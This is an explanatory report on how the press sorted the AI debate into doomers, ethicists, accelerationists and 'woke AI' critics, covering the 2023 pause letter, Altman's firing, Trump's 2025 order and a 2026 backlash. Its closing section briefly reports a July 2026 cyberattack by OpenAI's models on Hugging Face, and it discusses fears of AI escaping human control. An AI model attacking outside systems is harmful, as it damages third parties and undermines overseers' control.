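# The "AI culture war": how the press divided the AI debate into doomers, ethicists, accelerationists and critics of "woke AI"

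## What do journalists mean by the "AI culture war"?

Since 2023, journalists have used "AI culture war" for two public disputes about artificial intelligence, and the phrase alone doesn't make clear which one they mean. The disputes involve mostly different people. One is a left-right dispute about whether ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots give answers that lean liberal. The other is about risk, among people who fear that AI could end humanity, people who study the harm it already does, and people who want developers to build it faster.

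In the dispute over chatbots, "culture war" has its usual American meaning of a fight between left and right over values. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Culture Wars Are Coming for ChatGPT* (2023) appeared in February of that year, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Right-wing commentators had found that ChatGPT would praise the former CNN anchor Brian Stelter but not the conservative pundit Ben Shapiro. The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* appeared at about the same time and covered Elon Musk's reported plan for a rival chatbot. Two more headlines used the phrase within about a week of each other in early 2024, when Google was promoting its Gemini models and then apologising for the pictures they produced: RealClearBooks' *AI Companies Are Getting the Culture War They Deserve* (2024) and OAIMA's *The AI Culture Wars are Just Beginning* (2024),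 a reprint from WIRED. In July 2025 Kevin Roose wrote in the New York Times, in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, that the partisan fight over the rules of Facebook and Twitter had spread to chatbots, a comparison Bloomberg Businessweek had made more than two years earlier. The label was still current in March 2026, when Tina Nguyen (2026) used it in *AI is now part of the culture wars*, a newsletter for The Verge whose headline ends with "and real wars".

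Writers on the risk dispute have mostly preferred other words, often "factions". Kelsey Piper used it in Vox before ChatGPT existed, in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022). Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) and ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a reprint of a Washington Post guide to "AI's Rival Factions", followed in the spring of 2023. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) uses both "wars" and "factions". Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, originally a talk for incoming AI journalists, uses "tribes". In September 2026 the news agency AFP also used "AI wars", in a guide that eNCA published in South Africa as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). This report calls articles that sort people in the AI debate into named camps "faction maps".

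Journalists have also used "culture war" for the dispute over AI risk, but two newsletters applied it to different opponents about six months apart in 2023. *Inside the AI culture war* (Schreckinger 2023), in the 15 May edition of POLITICO's Digital Future Daily, described "feuding camps" of experts, with researchers on present harms such as biased algorithms on one side and researchers on human extinction on the other. It did not include accelerationists. Earlier uses of the term may well exist. In November, The Peak, a business newsletter, explained the brief dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wrote that zealots on both sides saw ordinary business decisions as fights in "a bigger culture war". Its two sides were the accelerationists and the effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning and is a large funder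 of work on AI risk.

Harry Law (2023), in *The coming AI ‘culture war’*, a column dated 28 May, used the term for a different conflict, between AI developers who keep their models behind a controlled interface to watch for misuse and developers who release them for anyone to download and modify.

### The four camps

**Doomers** think that AI is likely to destroy humanity. They worry about existential risk, or x-risk, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe people out. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio led the warnings in the months after ChatGPT's release. eNCA lists all three as doomers, along with Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, even though Yudkowsky would ban the technology that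 Amodei sells. The word is mostly used by opponents. Peter Clarke, in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calling the inner circle of "AI doomerism" a "lifestyle grift". Many of the people called doomers would say that they work in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems under control and doing what people intend. A few accept the name. Dazed, a culture magazine, reproduces an August 2023 post by Emmett Shear, who spent a few days as OpenAI's interim chief three months later. Shear wrote "I'm a doomer" and, in the same sentence, claimed to be an accelerationist about practically everything except human-level AI.

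**Ethicists** study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and poor labour conditions. Piper gives the example of a system that refuses women the credit card limits it would grant to equally qualified men, and Schreckinger cites unfair prison sentences and biased screening of job applicants. Well-known ethicists include Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and the linguist Emily Bender. The field calls itself "AI ethics", and few people object to that name, but Schreckinger also uses "social justice camp", which is a more political label. People sympathetic to the ethicists tend to see doomers and accelerationists as a single camp. The philosopher Émile Torres used to belong to the "rationalist" subculture, from which many doomers come. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Torres told Io Dodds that effective altruists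 and accelerationists were having "a family dispute" that ignored bias, discrimination and environmental damage.

**Accelerationists** want faster AI development and little regulation. Their best-known group is effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a name they chose themselves as a pun on effective altruism. It began in the summer of 2022 with the posts of a blogger called Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer. According to Dodds, Verdon starts from a contested proposal in physics that the universe favours forms of matter, including life, that use up available energy faster. He concludes that the purpose of existence is to maximise energy use, that capitalism and then ever more powerful AI are the means, and that delay would doom humanity to a single fragile planet. This is a large step from what the universe favours to what people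 ought to do, and some supporters don't rely on it. Nick Davidov, an investor, told Dodds that e/acc simply meant curing the problems of progress with more progress. Andreessen is the movement's most influential admirer. His manifesto of October 2023 equated slowing AI with murder. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* pointed out that it also listed "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names of a campaign against technology, so ethicists were his enemies as well.

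**Critics of "woke AI"** are conservatives who think that developers build chatbots to give left-wing answers, and who fear what will happen when schools and hospitals rely on them. Musk tweeted in December 2022 that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order on the subject, and Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, began investigating four technology companies. The camp calls what it opposes "woke AI" but has no settled name for itself, so journalists call its members "conservatives" or "right-wing commentators". Musk doesn't fit neatly into this camp, because three months after that tweet he also signed the doomers' best-known appeal, an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems.

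### The pause letter of March 2023

That appeal was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed. Semafor noted within days that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that containing AI might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

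Some of the letter's sharpest critics, including Gebru, were researchers who worked on the dangers of AI. They objected that it drew attention to speculative future risks and away from harms the industry was already causing. This public dispute over a call for restraint probably looked odd to outsiders, because both sides thought the companies were moving carelessly and wanted somebody to restrain them.

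It was also easy to report, because a disagreement about research priorities had turned into a document with a list of famous names on it and a second list of people who denounced it. The dispute became more personal in April, when Hinton left Google to warn about AI and critics complained that he had not backed female colleagues, including Gebru, when they raised concerns about bias there years before. He replied that Gebru's concerns "weren't as existentially serious". Congress held hearings on AI the following month. The day before the first one, Schreckinger argued in his newsletter that legislators who don't know what to worry about cannot know what to do. He also wrote that the feud was sabotaging an effective response to AI, but gave no example of a law or rule that it had delayed.

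More money was also at stake. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the technology industry had long treated AI safety the way a financier treats the arts, as something respectable to support without engaging with it very seriously. That was comfortable while powerful AI remained hypothetical, but it became harder after ChatGPT, when a six-month pause would have cost particular companies a great deal.

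The split predates ChatGPT. Piper's Vox article, published on 10 August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT's release, already describes the two groups. Teams in universities and major labs were working on privacy and bias, while other teams, fewer of them in the labs, were working on alignment, the problem of keeping powerful systems under human oversight. Her headline calls them "deeply divided". In November of that year the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, newly on leave at OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". Olle Häggström (2024), who reports the remark, thinks it exaggerated but closer to the truth than one would like. Aaronson also admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms, so even a prominent computer scientist could still be unaware of the quarrel in 2022.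 Specialists had known about it for years. Two of the people Schreckinger interviewed, Seth Baum and Carina Prunkl, had published papers on the divide in 2018 and 2020.

### What "culture war" implies

Schreckinger and Roose both use the phrase "culture war" without defining it. *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 23, 2026* (2026), a discussion thread on The Motte, a forum devoted to such arguments, offers a working definition. It describes culture-war issues as controversies that "fall along set tribal lines" and over which few committed people ever change their minds. Someone's view on one question then shows whose side they are on, and a concession looks like disloyalty. This suggests a different kind of fight from an ordinary policy dispute, in which opponents can bargain and a side that loses on one point can win on the next. The pause letter could have started a dispute of that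 ordinary kind, over whether six months was the right length, whether GPT-4 was the right threshold for the systems covered, and who should check that labs complied.

There is some evidence that the risk dispute had taken on this character by 2023. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an academic paper, treats the specifics of the pause letter as less important than the "nascent, identity-based conflict" it had revealed. Schreckinger's anonymous researchers described two social worlds. The ethicists were younger and more diverse and thought their opponents old, white and out of touch, while the x-risk researchers roomed with and dated one another. One interviewee said his mental health had improved after he muted the loudest people on both sides. Another recalled asking an x-risk researcher to turn off a light, which led to a long argument about the long-term pros and cons.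 These anecdotes come from a handful of people who had agreed to talk about how vicious their field was, and they concern manners more than substance. The researchers Schreckinger names saw less conflict on substance. Prunkl saw "a lot of common ground", and Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, denied that caution about AI systems is inherently at odds with justice in how they treat people.

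The Peak's example from November 2023 is better evidence of tribal thinking, because it shows people misreading an event. When Meta dissolved its responsible AI team, e/acc supporters hailed a victory for their cause, but the newsletter attributed the move to a continuing company restructuring and investment in generative AI. The "culture war" label fits Law's column badly, because the dispute he describes resembles an ordinary policy debate. He describes a spectrum of access to AI models, from tightly restricted to fully open, and calls for good-faith dialogue to find the middle ground.

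By 2026, people had also begun to use the same insults in the chatbot dispute and the risk dispute. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets after an Anthropic employee's resignation in September set off a public argument about AI risk. He sorted the posts of several dozen accounts into nine lines of attack. One cast effective altruism as a "doomer cult" and another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and both rose sharply right after the resignation. Johnston looked for accounts that were already pushing the backlash and is plainly critical of them, so his figures can't be used to show how widespread these views are. But the same circle of accounts was using both labels against the same people, who had mostly been talking about losing control of AI and had said little about the politics of chatbots.

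## How did news outlets draw the factions?

Journalists who sorted the AI debate into camps never agreed on how many there were. In the spring and summer of 2023, they usually counted three or more and included the ethicists, or at least their concerns. In November, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Over the next few months, journalists mostly described two camps, doomers and accelerationists, and left out the ethicists.

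The table compares nine maps from very different pieces of writing. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer 2023) is a short newsletter from Fortune, and *O.K., DOOMER* (Marantz 2024) is a long feature in The New Yorker. The Free Press sent a reporter to meet accelerationists in California, and Prospect, a British magazine, ran a column by the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman.

| Outlet | Date | Camps | Left out |
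|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | March 2023 | Five worries: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy, national security | Accelerationists, apart from one sentence |
| Washington Post, reprinted by ITPro Today | April 2023 | AI safety, AGI believers, doomers, ethicists | Accelerationists |
| Fortune (Meyer) | June 2023 | People warning of extinction, critics of Big Tech, Andreessen's free-marketeers | Anyone between the extremes |
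| New York Times essay, on Schneier on Security | September 2023 | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors | Accelerationists as a separate camp |
| The Free Press | December 2023 | Effective altruists, e/acc | Ethicists |
| Prospect | January 2024 | Doomers, accelerationists | Ethicists as a camp |
| The New Yorker (Marantz) | March 2024 | In its summary line, people who want AI faster and people who want to stop it | Ethicists |
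| Justen | December 2025 or later | AI safety, ethics and bias, e/acc, the "Tech Right", the "MAGA base" | Academics, China hawks, people who think AI is a normal technology |
| AFP, published by eNCA | September 2026 | Doomers, accelerationists, cautious companies | Ethicists |

None of the nine gives conservative critics of "woke AI" their own camp, although the dispute over "woke AI" was in the news before the first of the nine appeared. Justen's MAGA base comes closest, but he says it worries about jobs, child safety, and family and religious values.

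### The maps of spring and summer 2023

Within days of the pause letter, Semafor reported that the debate had divided the tech industry into factions. It briefly described four: researchers who want to race ahead, others who want caution, some who focus on social problems and others who want to stop for good. The article then dropped these groups and listed five things to worry about. One person can hold all five worries, and the article names a believer, Yudkowsky, only for the worry about killer robots. The two reporters also gave their own opinions, which come closer to describing factions than the list does. One thought that stopping AI would amount to halting technological progress, and that most of the other concerns came from older problems in society. The other thought that a small and wealthy subculture of effective altruists had dominated the conversation while poorly treated data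 labellers and the victims of deepfake porn got little attention.

The Washington Post guide that ITPro Today reprinted is the most careful early account of the factions. It described each camp's argument, the people and money behind it, and its influence. It also separated AI safety from the doomers, which few later accounts did. The two groups share beliefs and online forums, but the doomers treat disaster as certain. "AGI believers" are people excited about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software as capable as a human.

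The Post warned that the groups were "fairly fluid", and its details about money support this. The investor Peter Thiel gave $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's nonprofit, and Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to DeepMind, one of the Post's two main examples of an AGI-believing lab. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, helped seed the AI safety field and gave Yudkowsky's group about $14.8 million. Musk invested in DeepMind, brought the idea of AGI to OpenAI's other founders and was the largest donor to the institute behind the pause letter. Grouping the factions by funding alone would put doomers, safety researchers and AGI believers close together. It would put the ethicists far from them, because the Post names no donor for the ethicists and describes some as underfunded junior scholars.

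Meyer drew his factions from one week's news. He wrote his newsletter two days after hearing Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, speak in Berlin, and one day after Andreessen published an essay on how AI would save the world. He counted them and the people warning of extinction as "at least three extremes", and asked readers to email him if they knew of more. Meyer also noticed that opponents were using each other's arguments. Whittaker and Andreessen both thought that fears of extinction had no scientific basis, and Andreessen's warning that regulation could create a cartel of approved AI companies would have suited many critics of Big Tech. But Andreessen wanted everyone to build as fast as possible, while Whittaker was dismissive when Meyer asked about good uses for today's AI.

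A forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, describes another of these pairings. Boosters and doomers agree that AI is progressing extremely quickly, and both think "realists" do harm by refusing to admit it. According to the post, the AI debate confuses people in a way that the abortion and gun control debates don't, because most people see two sides to those issues, while AI has three, and which two agree depends on the question.

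In a New York Times essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders sorted people by whether they described the dangers of AI in terms of safety, ethics, security or economics. They thought they could tell what each group wanted from the words it used. The group they called warriors included both people worried about terrorists or China and people who, in their view, mostly wanted to make money. They agreed with the reformers, their name for the ethicists, and called that group's concerns urgent and well documented, but they described the doomsayers' claims as "hype".

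The warriors are the weakest category on this map. Justen considered a similar camp of "China hawks" for his guide but decided against it, because nearly everyone in Washington talks about beating China and people use the phrase to defend contradictory policies. AI safety advocates want to deny China advanced chips in order to beat it, while Trump's allies in the technology industry want to sell chips liberally for the same reason.

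### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The statement repeated the company's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not give safety or the speed of development as a reason. The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre.

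When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, it did not explain what he had been less than candid about, so journalists had to guess. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing*, published the next day, said the full story was unknown but suggested that the root of the conflict was Altman's haste to popularise and commercialise AI. It described the two sides as the scholars who invent AI and the entrepreneurs and investors who pay for it.

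By 30 November there were several competing explanations for the chaos at OpenAI. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) discussed a rumoured research breakthrough, which other sources had played down, and a quarrel over an academic paper in which Altman reportedly felt Toner had been too kind to OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Its author, Mathew Ingram, still treated the affair as a small version of a conflict between "two schools of thought", one that feared catastrophe and another, often called accelerationist, that thought the fear was overblown.

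The Free Press went further in December, describing the struggle as a contest between effective altruists and e/acc and concluding that with Altman back "the e/accs are in control". The evidence for this was thin. According to the article itself, Altman did not call himself e/acc. A single unnamed source said that almost all of the 770 employees who had threatened to quit unless he returned had an e/acc mindset, but people can threaten to leave a collapsing company whether or not they support e/acc. Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, also signed a letter supporting his return. Sutskever later testified that he was trying to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

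Some writers objected to the two-sided story straight away. On 27 November, Doctorow (2023) wrote in *The real AI fight* that effective altruists and effective accelerationists agreed about "something genuinely stupid". Werd I/O's *Effective obfuscation* quotes the technology critic Molly White, who argued that both ideologies assume a super-powerful AI will arrive soon. Like Torres, she thought this assumption drew attention away from the harms that AI does now.

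### Did the board fire Altman over AI safety?

Most of the later evidence supports the reason the board gave at the time. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the decision to fire him did not come from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. These findings call for caution because a committee of the new board commissioned the review after Altman's return. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that in May the new board cited the review against former directors who maintained that safety concerns had made the firing necessary.

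Witnesses in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had less reason to protect the company. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and that he had thought they should dismiss Altman (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. In video testimony that the jury saw in May 2026, Toner said that there was "no one single cause" and, Ortutay and O'Brien report, described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman told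 the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. The lawyers hired by the new board and a director whom that board replaced had little reason to give the same account, so their agreement about a loss of trust is substantial evidence.

The deposition also makes it hard to see the directors as a doomer bloc. Columbia Journalism Review had described Sutskever and Toner as two of the strongest advocates of caution. Sutskever testified that the two had not spoken often in 2023, that he thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish her article praising Anthropic while she was a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her from the board. After the firing, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, but Sutskever thought it definitely was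 not.

Safety was part of the dispute, though. One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on an internal safety review for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had heard this second-hand and did not know whether the review had taken place. Sun (2025), in *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, reports that the board seriously discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive, but still concludes that the crisis was a failure of governance and "wasn't ideology". That seems right about why the directors acted. But they had the power to act because OpenAI's founders, who thought AGI was too important and too dangerous to leave to investors, had put a nonprofit in charge of the company.

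The ideological explanation has persisted despite all this. Fortune (2025) noted in June that early accounts had stressed Altman's communication with the board, particularly about AI safety, and that reports of complaints from executives came later. That spring, the law review article *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) still gave AI safety as the stated rationale. AFP's September 2026 guide, on eNCA, refers to an "in-house coup" led by "safety-focused colleagues". The second phrase is a defensible description of the colleagues, but most readers will take it as their motive.

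### From two camps back to three

Zuckerman's column in Prospect, which the Berkman Klein Center (2024) at Harvard publicised that January, uses the boardroom story to introduce doomers and accelerationists. His own argument belongs to neither camp. He uses "TESCREAL", an acronym that Gebru and Torres coined to criticise a bundle of ideologies popular among AI developers, including effective altruism. He then raises ethicists' concerns about biased decisions in criminal justice and the American and British slant of the text that developers use to train chatbots. He leaves the ethicists out of his account of the factions because he roughly shares their view of the other two.

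Marantz's feature in The New Yorker ran with different titles and summary lines in print and online. The print summary contrasts people who want to build AI faster with people who want to "pull the plug". The online summary, under the title *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, contrasts people who expect machine intelligence to improve humanity with people who fear it may destroy us. Disagreements about policy and about forecasts don't divide people in the same way. Altman and Amodei, for example, have both endorsed a warning that AI could cause extinction, and both run companies that build it.

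*Among the A.I. Doomsayers* opens in the Berkeley flat of the AI safety researcher Katja Grace, among air purifiers and stored food. Covarrubias (2024), in a forum post with the same title, found the feature honest, balanced and even funny, and thought it showed AI safety in a good light. Paul Crowley, who appears in it, complained that it was more about the people than their ideas. This focus may also help explain why ethicists are missing, since few belong to the social scene it describes.

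Other writers explained why they largely left the ethicists out. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an excerpt from an MIT Technology Review article written during Trump's second term, mentions them in a parenthesis. The article is about what happens if the doomers lose credibility, and its author explains that this would help the accelerationists more than the ethicists. That is reasonable for one article, but when many writers make the same choice, readers can follow the subject for years without learning that the third camp exists. The Berkman Klein Center also uses a three-part scheme, the "AI Triad" of accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. It invited Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, to discuss the scheme with an advocate of progress and an AI safety campaigner.

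Justen drew the most detailed map, and he has an obvious conflict of interest, which he discloses at the top. He works for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives money from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy and "a major player in this story". He still lists the funder's personal, board and financial ties to Anthropic, including a stake worth more than $500 million that its main donor and his wife held. The bigger problem is his definition of a tribe, which requires shared infrastructure such as events, forums or funding sources. He therefore leaves out the view of the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, because nobody is hosting conferences or lobbying for it. This makes sense in a guide to who has influence, but it favours positions that have attracted donors.

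AFP's guide on eNCA again has three camps, but the third consists of large companies. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon talk about safety while staying on good terms with Washington, which AFP calls proceeding with caution. AFP therefore sorts this middle camp by political behaviour and the doomers by belief, which produces other odd placements besides Amodei's among the doomers. It puts Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, among the accelerationists because he dismisses their warnings, though that is not the same as wanting AI to develop faster. The guide does not mention bias or surveillance. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published the same month, objected that people often present the debate as a choice "between utopianism and apocalypse". It was more concerned with job losses, security and the power of the AI industry.

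### Where the maps put Altman

Altman appears on four of these maps, in a different place each time. In April 2023 the Post's guide, reprinted by ITPro Today, counted him among the AGI believers and quoted his view that AGI's benefits were too great for society to stop developing it forever. Five months later Schneier and Sanders put him with the warriors. He was asking for regulation to protect people from criminals and terrorists, but they suspected it would mainly protect OpenAI from start-ups. In December The Free Press called him the "poster boy" of e/acc because he had pushed so hard to sell AI and expand the company. AFP placed him in the cautious middle.

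The first three placements fall within eight months, and there is little sign that Altman changed his mind during them. He had tweeted "you cannot outaccelerate me" in 2022, and had also tweeted that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for accelerating AGI. In May 2023 he endorsed a statement, quoted by Justen, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who went by that statement alone would have called him a doomer. The writers who placed him used different criteria: his beliefs about AGI, the policies he asked for and whom they would benefit, and the way he ran his company. In August 2024 two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to him about a similar mismatch, between his public statements on the dangers of AI and reports that OpenAI was putting profit first.

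By 2026 OpenAI's position on regulation had changed. Altman was calling for regulation in 2023, but Justen reports that OpenAI later joined Trump's allies in the technology industry in arguing that the government should leave the private sector alone. That brought the company closer to the accelerationists, yet Altman moved the other way on the maps, from e/acc's poster boy to AFP's cautious middle. The accelerationists on AFP's map are mostly investors who oppose all regulation and call the doomers a cult. Altman looks cautious beside them because he still talks about the dangers of AI.

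## How did "woke AI" and party politics enter the fight?

Complaints about ChatGPT's politics began within weeks of its release at the end of November 2022. Conservative users gave it pairs of similar requests about rival politicians or groups, and posted the results when it granted one and refused the other. In January 2023 Nate Hochman of National Review asked ChatGPT for a story in which Donald Trump beat Joe Biden in 2020, and it refused. It did write one in which Hillary Clinton beat Trump. A single pair is weak evidence, because a chatbot can answer the same request differently on another day, but anyone could make and understand such a comparison.

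Christopher Rufo, an activist who had led the conservative campaign against critical race theory in schools, also made the complaint about government. Biden had just told federal agencies to use AI in ways that advance equity, and Rufo told his followers in February 2023 that this was "a special mandate for woke AI", the Washington Post reported.

Elon Musk told Fox News in April 2023 that he would build a rival product called "TruthGPT", and his new company, xAI, released a chatbot called Grok that November. In the same interview he argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would probably not wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. Musk was already treating political honesty and human survival as one problem, which helps to explain why he appears in two of the camps.

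Conservatives got a much stronger example of "woke AI" in February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and it drew some of them as Black or Asian. On 22 February Google suspended Gemini's ability to make pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, explained the next day that his engineers had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The tuning was meant to correct image generators, which had tended to draw professionals as white. Because Google admitted the error, it was hard to dismiss as a quirk of one user's request.

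### The executive order of July 2025

Trump brought the complaint into federal purchasing on 23 July 2025, when he signed an executive order and said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives three examples of bias without naming a company. One is recognisably Gemini, which had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI", using the same adjective that doomers use for human extinction.

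The order covers only the large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, that federal agencies buy. These models must follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means that answers to factual questions are accurate and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Ideological neutrality means that answers are not slanted towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must also not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet that last condition by disclosing the model's standing instructions or similar documents. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model.

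Brookings asked what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice. The order doesn't settle this, and its two principles can conflict. For example, the order counts the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias as DEI, but psychologists study unconscious bias, and a truthful model must be able to describe their findings.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, had 120 days to write guidance and took three weeks longer. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the principles largely into documentation requirements. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, for which OMB suggests comparing pairs of political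 questions, much as ChatGPT's critics had done. OMB dropped the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle and set no minimum score for models. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and the guidance lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

Since then agencies have handled the requirements differently. The Department of Energy (2026) passed them on to its purchasing staff in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, spent the summer working on a standard contract clause for AI. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with objections, and that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" was one of the points in dispute. The final clause, effective 19 October, mostly drops that phrase and the ban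 on embedding partisan judgements. It instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The GSA can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

The Pentagon kept the original language. In a memo dated 20 October, the procurement official John Tenaglia told the armed services that compliance was mandatory and gave them template wording for contracts, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

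### How "safety" joined the two disputes

The order has nothing to do with AI escaping human control. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (June 2024) traces the connection between the two subjects to the term "AI safety". Researchers had used it for about a decade to mean preventing an advanced system from turning on humanity. After ChatGPT, companies added guardrails, meaning filters and rules to reduce lies, bias and hate speech in chatbots' answers, and people called that safety too. Conservatives saw the guardrails as censorship, and Musk then led an effort to redefine safe AI as AI without them. Once "safety" covered both preventing disaster and moderating content, an opponent could attack both at once.

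Politicians' statements fit this account fairly well. Biden's executive order of October 2023, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and told agencies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, which also ended the duty to report safety tests. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, mocked AI that depicted George Washington as black, and promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias.

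Investors were not necessarily confused by the word "safety". In his June 2023 essay, a year before the Axios article, Marc Andreessen distinguished people who feared that AI would kill everyone from people who worried about harmful speech, and noted that the first group was frustrated that the terms were being mixed. He opposed both groups and called the advocates of speech rules "thought police". Axios credits Musk with turning "safety" against content rules, but by September 2026 he was among the industry leaders asking for more government oversight of AI.

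*The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, a September 2026 report by the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, makes the most explicit comparison with content moderation. It likens AI safety to the "trust and safety" teams that moderated social media, and presents both as partisan experts posing as neutral ones. Much of its evidence is biographical. One AI safety researcher used to work on disinformation and had called for special measures against Trump, and the head of METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do, had advocated open borders. Such facts may bear on whether the government should trust these people as overseers, but they can't show whether the models are dangerous.

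### The backlash of autumn 2026

The two disputes were closest after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts that drew 173 million views. Four days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and a July cyberattack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face. Sam Altman agreed with him that weekend.

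Trump responded on 14 September, writing that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, also quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Yet he also took credit for having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the danger was a hoax. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, noted that Trump blamed Democrats for the panic and listed it with climate change and the Russia investigation, so a dispute among AI specialists had become a partisan one, at least for him.

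Two days later, an account linked to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, declared that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to *P(doom)*, an article in a London student newspaper (Mathur, 2026). Critics called such attacks on effective altruism a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

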